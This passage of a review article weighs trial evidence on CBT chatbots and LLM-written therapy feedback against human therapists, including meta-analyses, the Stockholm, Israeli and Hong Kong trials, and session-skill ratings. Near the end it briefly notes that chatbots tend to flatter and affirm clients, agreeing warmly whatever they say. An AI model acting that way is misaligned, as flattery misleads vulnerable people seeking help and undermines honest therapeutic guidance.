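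Limbic's chatbot has more encouraging results. Habicht and colleagues studied 244 people having group CBT with NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression. The recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher among patients who used the chatbot between sessions, according to the 2025 review of CBT chatbots. These patients also attended more sessions and were less likely to drop out.

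The study was observational, so the patients who used the chatbot may have differed from the rest to begin with. To plan their own trial, McFadyen and colleagues used records from 240 patients, possibly many of the same people, at an NHS service that offered the app. The 147 patients counted as users had chosen to install it, and the other 93 had never logged in. Patients who install an optional app are probably more motivated, and might have attended more sessions and recovered more often without it. Both results could also be right, if the app helps more when a therapist sets the exercises and asks about them the following week.

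### Why the pooled estimates differ

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into a weighted average. Nine of the 14 reviews that Tieu and colleagues summarised included one. Yuan and colleagues published another in November 2026. Later that month, *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) described a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 20 trials of chatbots that write their own replies. In the table, positive numbers mean that chatbot users had fewer symptoms than the comparison group, and an asterisk means that the confidence interval includes zero.

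| Trials in the review | Depression | Anxiety | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 trials, mostly with adults | 0.29 | 0.29 | Tieu and colleagues |
| 18 trials of AI chatbots | 0.26 | 0.19 | Tieu and colleagues |
| 15 trials with people aged 12–25 | 0.61 | 0.06* | Tieu and colleagues |
| 8 trials in Asia | 0.46 | 0.07* | Tieu and colleagues |
| 10 trials of CBT chatbots | 0.40 | 0.03* | Yuan and colleagues |
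| 20 trials of generative chatbots | 0.21 | 0.14* | Yesil |

All six show a small to moderate benefit for depression, and most show little or no benefit for anxiety. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because chatbots rarely use exposure, a standard part of CBT for anxiety in which people gradually face what they fear. Only one of their ten trials included it. Exposure may also be hard to do safely with a chatbot, since the chatbot cannot see how distressed someone is becoming. Nobody has yet tested whether adding exposure would make chatbots as effective for anxiety as they are for depression.

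The reviews' agreement on depression is weaker evidence than it looks, because they often include the same trials. The 14 reviews list 195 studies in total, but only 107 after removing duplicates. Two of the reviews have 44% of their combined studies in common.

The reviews also sorted the chatbots differently, which makes it hard to say whether newer systems work better. Tieu and colleagues point out that Woebot counts as an AI chatbot in one review and not in another. In one review, scripted chatbots had a small but significant effect on depression (0.27). The estimate for AI chatbots was larger (0.41) but so imprecise that the true effect could have been harmful. Yuan and colleagues found almost identical effects for eight chatbots that choose from prepared replies (0.25) and two that write their own (0.27).

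Those last two numbers are both oddly far below the overall average of 0.40, probably because the trials were weighted differently. The overall average comes from a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials and therefore gives small trials almost as much weight as large ones. The subgroup averages appear to give large trials much more weight. Weighted that way, the overall effect would be about 0.26.

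The small trials had more impressive results. This can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, and a statistical test for such a pattern was positive (p = 0.03). But the test is unreliable with only ten trials, and a second method found no sign of missing studies. Trial quality doesn't settle the matter either, because the better-quality trials had larger effects in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, a meta-analysis of 15 trials.

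The statistical significance of an average effect can also depend on the method used. Yesil reports a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.41 for the effect of generative chatbots on depression. When the reviewers switched to a method that allows for more uncertainty, the interval widened to between −0.04 and 0.46, which includes zero. They also judged that 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

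*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) pools 11 trials and reports an average effect on depression of 0.46, with an interval from −0.10 to 1.02. It also gives a p-value of 0.01, which doesn't fit an interval that includes zero. The results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a very large benefit to a moderate harm. Much of this variation came from one trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who ran the 2017 Woebot study.

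Yuan and colleagues found that chatbots had a larger effect on depression when compared with books (0.53) than with waitlists (0.19) or usual care (0.09, not significant). One would expect the effect to be larger against a waitlist than against a book.

This probably has more to do with the trials than with books. The five trials that used books had only 312 participants in total, and four of them recruited students or other young adults. The Malawian trial, which found a tiny effect, supplied 487 of the 814 people in the waitlist comparisons. Yuan and colleagues also report a larger effect in young adults (0.58) than in middle-aged ones (0.17), but the four trials with young adults are all among the five that used books. They must have counted the Malawian trial as middle-aged, because the average for young adults could not otherwise be so high, although their table gives its participants'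 ages as 18 to 29. The data therefore can't separate the effects of age, trial size and comparison group.

Trials that give both groups the same content are more informative, and in those trials the chatbot's advantage in reducing symptoms disappears, as it did for Limbic's app and the Japanese course. A chatbot can more easily outperform an e-book of general advice than a workbook with the same exercises. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a meta-analysis of trials with students, handles this problem sensibly. It separates trials that compared two conversational programs from those with weaker comparisons, and does not combine results from the end of treatment with later ones.

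### After the first few weeks

There is little evidence on whether the benefits last. Only four of the ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' analysis included a follow-up, two after one month and two after three, and the researchers judged these too few and too varied to combine. Fido's users were still less depressed and anxious a month later than they had been at the start. Therabot's users kept their gains until the eighth week, but they still had the chatbot, so the trial didn't test what happens when people stop using it. The reviewers in Yesil's report found few results beyond three months.

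In a longer trial, access to a generative chatbot did not reduce new and expectant mothers' anxiety or depression over a full year, Yesil (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*. About one in eight women has depressive symptoms around the time of a birth, according to Shroff (2026) in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*.

A chatbot may not help much if people stop using it. Limbic users' average time in the app fell from 21 minutes in the first week to 5 minutes in the sixth, while the workbook group's fell from 7 minutes to 30 seconds.

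## When a chatbot and a person deliver the same treatment, do patients improve equally?

Nobody knows yet. The most careful trial on the question was too small to answer it, and in most of the others the machine and the human helper gave different kinds or amounts of help. Trials that compare a chatbot with a person are also rare. Therabot's developers compared it only with a waitlist. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review covering 23 sets of studies with students, lists only waitlists, reading material, simple digital tools and other chatbots as comparison groups.

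Trials in Sweden and China came closest to comparing a chatbot and a person delivering the same treatment. In the Swedish trial, the chatbot and the therapists supported the same online course, and in the Chinese trial they followed the same treatment guidelines.

### The Stockholm trial

Hlynsson and colleagues gave all their treated patients the same nine-week online CBT course for social anxiety, based on a Swedish self-help book. The course had patients test their fears by doing things they would normally avoid. Four of the six groups, 176 people, also received written comments on their homework about once a week. An LLM, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.1, wrote the comments for half of them and was instructed to match the style and clinical content of a therapist's feedback. The 13 psychology students and psychologists wrote the comments for the other half.

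The non-inferiority margin was 3.32 points on the SPIN, which is 0.30 times the standard deviation of scores at the start (11.07). After nine weeks, patients with AI feedback scored an estimated 1.15 points higher (slightly more anxious) than patients with human feedback. The 95% confidence interval ran from −3.62 to 5.91 (standard error 2.41). Its upper end is above the margin, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority.

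Hlynsson and colleagues put their chance of passing at 50–60%, but it was probably lower. With an interval this wide, the AI group would have had to finish about 1.4 points ahead of the human group to pass. If the two kinds of feedback were equal, that would happen by luck in fewer than three trials out of ten. Even the 480 participants they had planned for might not have been enough, because with the same dropout and spread of scores, a difference of exactly zero would still have narrowly failed. To pass with the difference they actually observed, they would have needed roughly 850 people in the feedback groups instead of 176.

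They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which suggests that the two kinds of feedback are probably close. It gave about a 79% chance that they differ by less than the margin, about a 17% chance that AI feedback is worse by more than the margin, which the researchers themselves would call a meaningful loss, and a 4% chance that it is better by more than the margin. The results for depression and general anxiety were more precise. The AI group could have been worse by at most about 2 points on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, though only 95 people filled those in at the end.

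The raw scores look less favourable to the AI. Among people who completed the final SPIN, those with AI feedback averaged 28.2, against 24.2 for those with human feedback. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) gives the human-feedback average as about 26, which makes the gap look about half as big.

The main estimate of 1.15 also uses the weekly scores of people who dropped out. It assumes, in effect, that they would have continued like people with similar scores who stayed. Nobody can check this assumption, but the estimate is still a better guide than the raw scores.

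#### Did the feedback do anything?

The 176 people who received feedback did no better than the 44 who took the same course without it, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. If anything, they did 0.96 points worse (d = 0.09), with an interval from 4.69 points better to 6.60 points worse.

The trial could detect the effect of the course as a whole, but it was not clearly able to detect the effect of the feedback, the only part that the AI supplied. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this. Similar results from AI and human feedback are therefore weak evidence that the AI can do a therapist's job.

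The result doesn't show that feedback is useless, either, because the interval includes a benefit of 4.69 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. That is more than most researchers would expect written comments to add.

#### The psychologist in the loop

Encouragingly, the psychologist who checked the AI's messages changed none of them, but the 88 patients could have received at most about 790 messages over the nine weeks. With a sample that small, the true rate of messages needing changes could still be as high as about one in 260. For a service sending thousands of messages a week, that rate would mean several such messages every week.

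Psychologist Per Carlbring, who led the study, said in the university's announcement, "We have not shown that AI can replace psychologists". The trial tested drafts written by AI and checked by a professional.

The researchers began recruiting patients in August 2025 but did not register the trial publicly until April 2026, when recruitment was ending. Readers therefore can't use the registry to confirm that the margin and the main outcome were set before recruitment began, although an ethics board had approved the study in March 2025. Carlbring also disclosed receiving fees from OpenAI within the past three years.

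### Did it matter who patients thought was writing?

Applicants expected more from a human, as the credibility ratings described earlier show. Of the 263 who entered the trial, 49% said they would choose a human to write their feedback, 13% would choose an AI, and most of the rest had no preference.

Yet people who were told, truthfully or not, that an AI was writing to them finished 0.73 points less anxious than people who were told it was a human. The interval ran from 5.52 points less anxious to 4.06 points more anxious. The researchers also tested whether being wrong about the source made a difference, but that interval was almost 20 points wide, so the result is very uncertain.

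At the end of treatment, patients guessed who had written their feedback.

| Actual writer | What patients heard | Average guess (0 = certainly an AI, 100 = certainly a human) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 58 |
| AI | Human | 35 |
| Human | AI | 30 |
| AI | AI | 22 |

What people were told moved their guesses by 20 points on average, so the deception had some effect. But even among those told that a human was writing, most of the group averages were on the AI side or near the middle of the scale. People had reason to be suspicious, because they had all agreed that the researchers might mislead them and the recruitment material mentioned AI. The trial therefore compared people who were fairly sure they had an AI with people who were unsure, so it can't show what would happen to patients who were confident that a person was reading their homework. Patients also made their guesses after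 treatment, when they already knew how well it had gone.

It is too early to accept the researchers' suggestion that the barrier to AI support may lie in people's expectations and not in the results. They did not show that the results were equal, and people who strongly object to AI had probably not signed up.

Therapeutic alliance grew over the nine weeks. It did not differ significantly between patients who received AI feedback and those who received human feedback, or between patients who were told their feedback came from AI and those who were told it came from a person. According to Stockholm University, some patients who received AI feedback replied that nobody had ever understood them so well and that the therapist had chosen the right profession.

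Hlynsson and colleagues then examined whether alliance came before improvement or after it. They averaged each patient's ratings within each of three phases of the course and tested whether alliance in one phase predicted symptoms in the next, after accounting for earlier symptoms. A patient who rated the alliance one point higher than another tended to score 0.11 points lower on the SPIN in the next phase (p = 0.037). Symptoms did not significantly predict later alliance.

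The researchers read this as a sign that alliance may help cause recovery, whoever writes the feedback. The evidence is thin because it comes from 86 people, the effect is small, and, as they acknowledge, it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The analysis also compares different people, and patients who take easily to a treatment may recover faster for other reasons, such as being more hopeful or having more time for the exercises. The researchers tried a model that separates such lasting differences from week-to-week changes, but they had too few patients to fit it.

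### Students posing as a chatbot

Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in some respects. Each participant had two one-hour text conversations a week for four weeks, with either a chatbot or a person. Both kinds of helper worked from the same CBT guidelines, and neither followed a fixed session plan. Participants could not reach the chatbot outside their appointments, so the two groups got the same amount of help. All participants believed their helper was an AI.

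The human helpers were undergraduates in psychology and psychiatry, not therapists, though they were better prepared than most volunteers. Thirty students trained for three months, practising with simulated clients and taking standardised tests of competence. The researchers kept the best ten, and a psychotherapist with more than ten years' experience supervised them throughout.

Anxiety fell about half as much among people who used the chatbot as among the students' clients. Chatbot users improved only in the first two weeks, while the students' clients kept improving until the end. In interviews, the chatbot's users liked its convenience but called it formulaic. They said it missed emotional nuance, asked unproductive questions and gave advice that was too idealistic to follow. The researchers suspect that some users lost interest for these reasons.

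That explanation is plausible, and the students' clients did report more benefit. But in the main analysis, neither group ended up significantly less anxious than the 30 people who had received no help. As in Stockholm, we can't learn much from the trial about whether a machine could replace the human helpers, because it didn't show that they did any good.

The chatbot also ran on an old model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that was available in October 2023, a year before the trial. The Stockholm researchers used a model several generations newer. GPT-3.5 tended to give stock replies, which may no longer be a problem, so the gap between the two groups is poor evidence about current systems. But a better model might have made no difference to anxiety, since CBT chatbots had almost no effect on it in the pooled analysis by Yuan and colleagues.

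Huang and colleagues rightly call their study exploratory. The 90 participants, mostly students with an average age of 20, are a subset of a larger registered project, and the researchers chose the subset afterwards. They give conflicting dates for this. They report settling the selection criteria in April 2024, after the larger project had finished its initial data collection, but also report that the trial ran from August to October 2024. They state that they fixed the criteria before looking at the results, which readers have to take on trust.

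### Chatbots against other kinds of human help

Three more trials compared a chatbot with human helpers who were doing a different job. They are useful for practical decisions, such as whether a student service should offer an app or a therapy group, but we can't tell from them whether having a human helper made the difference.

#### Therapy three times a week in Ukraine

*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025) reports a trial with 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in active war zones. Half used a chatbot called Friend for daily support, and the other half had hour-long therapy sessions three times a week. Anxiety scores fell by 30% with the chatbot and 45% with therapy on the Hamilton scale, which is rated by an interviewer, and by 35% and 50% on the Beck inventory, which patients fill in themselves.

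Therapy did better on both measures, and because the researchers assigned the women at random, the gap is more credible than one found by comparing separate studies, as was done for Therabot. The paper attributes the gap to the emotional depth and adaptability of human therapists, but the amount of treatment could explain it just as well. Three hours a week is about three times what most therapy patients get, and few health services could offer it. The trial also had no untreated group, so it doesn't show how much of the 30% was due to the chatbot.

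Friend may not have used AI. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* describes a Ukrainian program, also called Friend, that runs on Telegram and follows a decision tree without AI. It offers psychological first aid, which is advice for coping with the first hours and months after a traumatic event. If this is the program in the trial, it is unsurprising that its first-aid exercises did worse than intensive therapy, and the result is little evidence about LLMs.

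#### Group therapy in Israel

In the largest trial comparing a chatbot with human-led treatment, the chatbot did better. For *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues recruited 977 distressed university students in Israel and randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of either a chatbot called Kai or face-to-face group therapy, or to a waitlist. Kai works through ordinary messaging apps and draws on CBT, mindfulness and several other approaches. Software scans the conversations for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review what it flags. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) appears to describe the same trial, with 995 students and nearly identical results.

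Licensed psychologists led the groups for 90 minutes a week, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026). Students attended about ten of the 12 sessions, or 77 minutes a week on average. Kai's users spent an estimated 82 minutes a week with it. The two treatments therefore took similar amounts of time, although group members shared a therapist and each Kai user talked with the chatbot one-on-one.

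At the end, Kai's users scored 2.1 points lower on the GAD-7 than the therapy groups did. Kai's users had improved by only 0.9 points, and the rest of the gap arose because anxiety rose by 1.2 points in the therapy groups, as it did on the waitlist. Shoshani told Dolan that the trial took place during a long period of national stress, which may explain the rise. Kai seems to have partly protected students from it, and the therapy groups did not.

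Surprisingly, 12 weeks with a psychologist had no effect on anxiety, even though 91% of the students called the sessions helpful. Perhaps the mixed group programme did too little about each student's particular worries. Outperforming a treatment that had no effect on anxiety doesn't show that Kai would outperform an effective one, such as individual CBT.

Depression gives a better comparison because group therapy did help somewhat with it. On the PHQ-9, students in group therapy finished 1.25 points below the waitlist, and Kai's users finished 1.91 points below it. The difference of 0.65 points favoured Kai (interval 0.01 to 1.30), but it did not pass the stricter significance test the researchers used because they had several outcomes. Three months later the difference was 0.86 points, and the interval included zero. So Kai was at least about as good as group therapy for depression in these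 students, and this result is more precise than the one from Stockholm.

Among students who started at or above the usual GAD-7 cut-off of 10, 56.5% of Kai's users finished below it, compared with 10.4% in the therapy groups and 7.3% on the waitlist. A cut-off exaggerates some changes, since a student who goes from 10 to 9 counts as a success. But gaps this large still suggest that the most anxious students gained far more than the small average change implies.

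Kai's estimated effect on anxiety was also larger for lonelier students, at 2.92 points for the very lonely and 1.14 for the least lonely. In the therapy groups, too, lonely students' anxiety fell more than that of their less lonely peers, but lonely students' well-being improved less.

One reason for caution is that Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. The students also knew which treatment they had received, all the outcomes came from questionnaires they filled in, and about a third did not respond at the three-month follow-up. Well-being among Kai's users rose by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, less than the 10 points considered clinically relevant. The researchers think conversational AI is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

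#### A nurse hotline in Hong Kong

In the winter of 2022–23, Chen, Lam and colleagues asked 124 parents of young children in Hong Kong to use either a chatbot or a telephone line staffed by nurses (*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, 2025). They measured depression and anxiety before and straight after the conversation. Depression scores fell by 1.5 points with the chatbot and 0.7 with the nurses, and anxiety scores fell by 1.3 and 0.3. None of the differences between the groups was significant, and the researchers describe the chatbot as comparable to the hotline.

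After adjusting for starting scores, parents who used the chatbot scored 0.9 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire than those who called the nurses. The paper's figures imply an interval from about 2.2 points better to 0.4 points worse, which would pass almost any non-inferiority margin. This is still the weakest evidence in this section. Parents started at about 5 points on average, so their scores had little room to improve. The PHQ-9 also covers the past two weeks, which makes it the wrong tool for measuring the effect of a conversation that has just ended. Finally, 21 of the 62 parents in the nurse group never returned the second questionnaire, while everyone in the chatbot group did.

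The people who called the nurses did not improve significantly on either scale, so this study also compared the chatbot with help that had no measurable effect. The chatbot's developers had given it information about COVID-19 vaccines, government rules and healthcare procedures, so it wasn't a therapist in any case.

### Having someone to answer to

Older research on online therapy gives a reason to expect human helpers to do better. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which internet CBT with a therapist's support worked about as well as face-to-face therapy for a wide range of conditions. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis of text-based online treatments, by Koelen and colleagues, in which support from a person reduced symptoms slightly more than automated support did, and more people with human support kept to the treatment.

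One common explanation is accountability. A patient who knows her therapist will look at her worksheet on Thursday has a reason to fill it in on Wednesday, especially if she agreed to the deadline, thinks the therapist is on her side and respects the therapist's judgement. An app can send a reminder too, but nobody will be disappointed if she ignores it. On this view, a human helper's comments matter less for what they teach than for showing that somebody is waiting for the homework. An LLM could then write equally good comments and still have more patients drop out.

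The Stockholm figures show no sign of that. With each kind of feedback, 48 of 88 patients completed the final SPIN. What patients were told about the source made little difference either. Of the 89 told that a human was writing to them, 46 stayed long enough to guess the source at the end, as did 46 of the 87 told that it was an AI. In the self-help group, which received no feedback, 45% gave a final score, compared with 55% of those who had feedback. With only 44 people in the self-help group, that gap could easily be chance.

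This is a weak test of accountability, though, because filling in a questionnaire is much easier than starting a conversation with a stranger, which is the kind of task patients are tempted to skip. Also, judging by their guesses, few patients were confident that a person was reading their answers and might be disappointed in them.

The Japanese trial by So and colleagues suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on a person, because the AI's replies helped more people continue the treatment even though no person was waiting for their worksheets. Getting a response may be encouraging in itself.

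Accountability can also drive people away. A patient who has done none of her homework may cancel the appointment to avoid admitting it. Chatbot users in the trial by Huang and colleagues said they felt less stigma and found it easier to disclose personal matters. Shoshani made a similar argument to Dolan, that shame and the fear of being a burden hold people back when they talk to other people. Which effect is stronger probably varies from patient to patient, and a trial's average result would not show that variation.

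Keeping people in treatment also does not guarantee that they get better. In the Israeli trial, 72% of the group therapy students attended at least ten of the 12 sessions, while 61% of Kai's users were still active in the last week. The two figures measure different things, but the therapy groups clearly retained their members well, and those members' anxiety still rose. The extra persistence in the Japanese trial did not reduce depression either.

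Carlbring proposes that an AI draft the feedback and a psychologist read and approve it, which would keep a person involved but take less of the therapist's time. At 20 minutes per patient per week, a therapist with 30 patients spends ten hours a week on feedback. If checking a draft took five minutes, for illustration, the same work would take two and a half hours, and the therapist could support four times as many people. Patients could also be told, truthfully, that a psychologist reads what they send. The Stockholm group plans a larger trial to test whether AI feedback is fully equivalent to a therapist's. Unless that trial can also show that feedback beats self-help, it will have the same problem as the first.

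## Can an AI system conduct a therapy session as skilfully as a therapist?

The best AI systems can probably conduct a single typed session as skilfully as a therapist, at least with people who are not seriously ill. But a good session is weak evidence that the patient will get better. Researchers still study sessions because a recovery trial can require hundreds of patients and months of follow-up, whereas an experienced clinician can read and score a transcript in an afternoon.

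Most studies that rate whole sessions use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors also use to assess trainees. A rater scores the therapist from 0 to 6 on each of 11 skills, for a total out of 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for adequate competence. Some skills matter in any kind of therapy, such as understanding the patient and pacing the session well. Others are more specific to CBT, such as setting an agenda, agreeing on homework, and asking questions that help patients see for themselves what is wrong with a thought.

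### Limbic's trial against licensed therapists

The most favourable result for AI comes from Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. They randomly assigned 227 people to a live, unscripted session with an ordinary LLM (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same LLM with extra software called the Limbic Layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

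The layer adds clinical reasoning to a general-purpose LLM. It adds little while the user is just chatting and most during a structured therapeutic exercise. With the layer, the LLMs scored higher than the therapists on every skill, including empathy and CBT technique. They also scored 43% higher on average than the same LLMs without it, and the gain was similar for all four LLMs.

The most striking figure is that 74.3% of AI sessions "scored higher than the top 10% of human therapy sessions". This probably means that 74.3% of the AI sessions passed a mark that only a tenth of the therapists' sessions reached. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average AI session scored almost two standard deviations higher than the average human one, which would be a very large gap. Limbic's website ties the figure to "clinician wellbeing ratings", but its press release leaves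 those words out, so it is unclear which score the figure refers to.

Unlike the clinicians, the people in the sessions gave the AI and the therapists ratings that did not differ significantly. The clinicians may have seen skills that patients can't judge, or the scale may put a lot of weight on things that patients don't much care about.

Limbic makes the software, and its own staff led the study. Random assignment and blinded raters protect well against bias in the scoring, but not against bias in the choice of therapists for comparison. How well the therapists did depends on who they were and how used they were to working by text.

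### Recovery among Limbic's users

Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Some were North Americans looking for well-being support, and others were NHS patients who used the app alongside a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

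This does not show that the layer caused the recoveries. The layer is most active in structured sessions, so the people with the most exposure to it were those who kept doing the exercises. They may have been more determined to begin with, as may also have been true in Limbic's earlier NHS study.

A made-up example shows how easily this could produce the whole difference. Suppose the layer has no effect, and 60% of determined users recover but only 25% of the others do. If determined users make up three quarters of the high-exposure group and one quarter of the low-exposure group, the recovery rates will be 51% and 34%, almost exactly what Limbic found.

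Differences between the two populations could mislead in the same way. If the NHS patients did more structured sessions than the North Americans, some of the benefit of their therapists' work would be attributed to the layer. Limbic could test the layer's effect by switching it on for a random half of its users. In the company's randomised trial of its app against a workbook, symptoms fell about equally in both groups.

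### Strong on empathy, weaker on technique

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) reached a more modest conclusion in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. Each of 65 university students had one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot about a problem such as perfectionism or presentation anxiety. The researchers excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder.

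*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system in which one LLM talked to the student while another tracked the time and the conversation. The second model signalled when the first should move from building a connection to working out what kept the problem going, then to a CBT technique, and finally to closing the session.

Trained graduate students rated the transcripts, and the researchers compared the scores with those of human therapists in earlier studies. The chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment and the therapists 40.3. The chatbot reached the threshold of 40 in only 30 of its 65 sessions. Herbener told Dolan that the variation surprised the team. But the human average was barely above the threshold, so many of the therapists' sessions must have fallen short too.

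How the chatbot compares with therapists depends on which earlier studies one trusts. It scored significantly worse than the therapists across all 17 studies in the comparison (d = −0.30), about level with those in the six studies that the researchers judged to be of high quality (d = −0.08, not significant), and clearly better than those in the five of medium quality (d = 0.52). The therapists in the remaining, weaker studies must have scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because they were rated too generously.

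The scores for individual skills are more informative than the total. The chatbot did better than therapists at showing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. It did worse at identifying the beliefs behind a problem, guiding students to their own insights and fitting the technique to the person. Chatbot users in the Chinese trial by Huang and colleagues similarly called their chatbot formulaic.

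The raters knew they were scoring an AI, which may have affected their scores. They also read the session as text, whereas the scale's designers expected raters to hear or watch it. Both problems make the comparison with earlier studies less reliable.

*New Research* (2025), an announcement by the American Psychiatric Association, reports that human therapists surpassed ChatGPT, but the study had only one human therapist. According to Psychiatric News (2025), ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, and a psychiatrist with experience in CBT each spent 45 minutes treating the same actor, who was playing a patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees read the two transcripts without knowing that AI was involved, and rated the psychiatrist higher on most skills. This evidence is weaker than the number of raters suggests, because their ratings can establish that one session was better than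 the other, but not how a second psychiatrist would have done. GPT-3.5 is also very old by now.

A chatbot's failure to follow the structure of a CBT session may be easier to fix than its failure to adapt to the patient. *TherapyGym* (2026) tested eight LLMs in conversations with simulated patients, with another LLM as the judge. All eight were weak at setting an agenda and assigning homework. The paper suggests that models may need specific training for these steps, but each model had only five replies to greet the patient, explore the problem and plan the week ahead. A second model that tracks the time, like the one Herbener and colleagues used, can prompt the chatbot to discuss homework before the session ends. It is much harder to write an instruction that would help a chatbot notice that a particular student's perfectionism is really a fear of disappointing her father.

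### Comparing single replies

In a cheaper kind of study, an AI and a therapist answer the same written problem, and readers judge which answer is better. AI usually does well in these studies. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) gave 18 short scenes from couple therapy to ChatGPT and to 13 experts, most of them psychologists. Each expert had a month to respond to half the scenes, knowing they were competing with an AI. The experts voted for the best human replies, and the research team picked the best of ChatGPT's.

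For each scene, 830 American adults saw either the human reply or ChatGPT's. They rated it on five statements, such as whether the helper understood the speaker, for a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the experts 26.1. The paper reports this as a very large effect (d = 1.63). However, under the paper's own model, ratings of a given kind of reply have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the gap is only about half a standard deviation.

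ChatGPT's replies were also almost twice as long. The researchers had separately used software to score each reply for empathy and connection, and ChatGPT scored higher on both. After they accounted for length and the mix of parts of speech, neither difference was statistically significant. They had only 36 replies to analyse, too few to conclude much more.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's answers to six letters from a Swedish newspaper's mental health advice column with the answers by the newspaper's experts. After giveaways such as bullet points were removed, 43 licensed clinicians rated both sets of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored 3.45 for sharing the letter writer's feelings, and the experts scored 3.05. GPT-4 also scored significantly higher for the wish to help, but its smaller leads on scientific quality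 and on understanding the letter writer's perspective could have been due to chance. One columnist wrote four of the six expert answers, so the study comes close to comparing GPT-4 with a single person.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated answers from ChatGPT and Gemini above those of other therapists on all six qualities they judged.

These studies are good evidence that LLMs can write kind, sensible advice, but weaker evidence that they can conduct therapy, because a therapist often has reason to say less. In CBT, a short question that leads the client to an answer may be more useful than a full, sympathetic explanation, but it will look thin when read on its own. Someone who reads only one reply also can't tell whether the AI would have agreed just as warmly if the client had said the opposite. Herbener told Dolan that assessments of AI therapists may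 need new methods that account for this tendency to flatter and affirm.

### What happens when readers know the source?

Readers are bad at telling AI replies from human ones. In the study by Hatch and colleagues, they correctly identified 56% of the experts' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's, where guessing would give 50%. The Swedish clinicians were right 45% of the time. Yet readers' ratings were more closely linked to whether they believed a reply came from an AI than to whether it did.

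| Who wrote the reply | Who the reader thought wrote it | Average rating (5–35) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Therapist | 30.0 |
| Therapist | Therapist | 28.8 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 25.5 |
| Therapist | ChatGPT | 22.7 |

Hatch and colleagues call this an attribution bias, meaning people mark a reply down because they think a machine wrote it. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret their results the same way. The clinicians gave answers 4.12 for sharing the writer's feelings when they thought an expert had written them, and 2.42 when they thought an AI had.

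The readers' opinions of a reply could easily have influenced their guesses about who wrote it, rather than the reverse. They were not told who wrote each reply, and someone who finds a reply cold may conclude that a machine wrote it. The readers in the American study even rated each reply before guessing its author. Researchers have to reveal the source to measure how knowing it affects readers' opinions.

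For *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) asked 140 young adults in India to rate replies to ten everyday problems, such as a lack of motivation. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote half of the replies, and master's students in clinical psychology wrote the rest. The participants believed that every reply came from a human counsellor, and they rated ChatGPT's higher for authenticity, professionalism and practicality.

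Six months later, 111 of them rated the same replies with the sources labelled. Ratings of ChatGPT's replies hardly changed, but ratings of the students' replies rose by about half a standard deviation. The students' replies now scored higher on authenticity (d = 0.45), and the other two differences were not significant. Knowing the source seems to have raised people's opinion of the students' replies without lowering their opinion of ChatGPT's. But the study had no group that rated the replies a second time without labels, so the loss of 29 participants or the passing of time may explain some of the change.

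*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which people received replies and rated how heard they felt. AI replies scored higher overall, but they lost this advantage when people believed an AI had written them. When all the replies were labelled accurately, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans.

A blinded comparison therefore probably makes AI look better than it would in real use, where patients normally know what is replying. Knowing this may not affect recovery much, since the patients in Stockholm did about as well whichever source they were told they had, though that result was imprecise.

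### From a skilful session to a healthier patient

Researchers have had trouble showing that patients of more skilful therapists recover more. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome*, pooled 17 findings on therapists' rated competence and their patients' results. The average correlation was 0.07, which was not significantly different from zero. The link was stronger in studies of depression.

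If this correlation also held for AI, an advantage of two standard deviations in rated skill (roughly what Limbic's most striking figure implies) would predict an advantage of only 0.14 standard deviations in symptoms, which is less than a conventional small effect.

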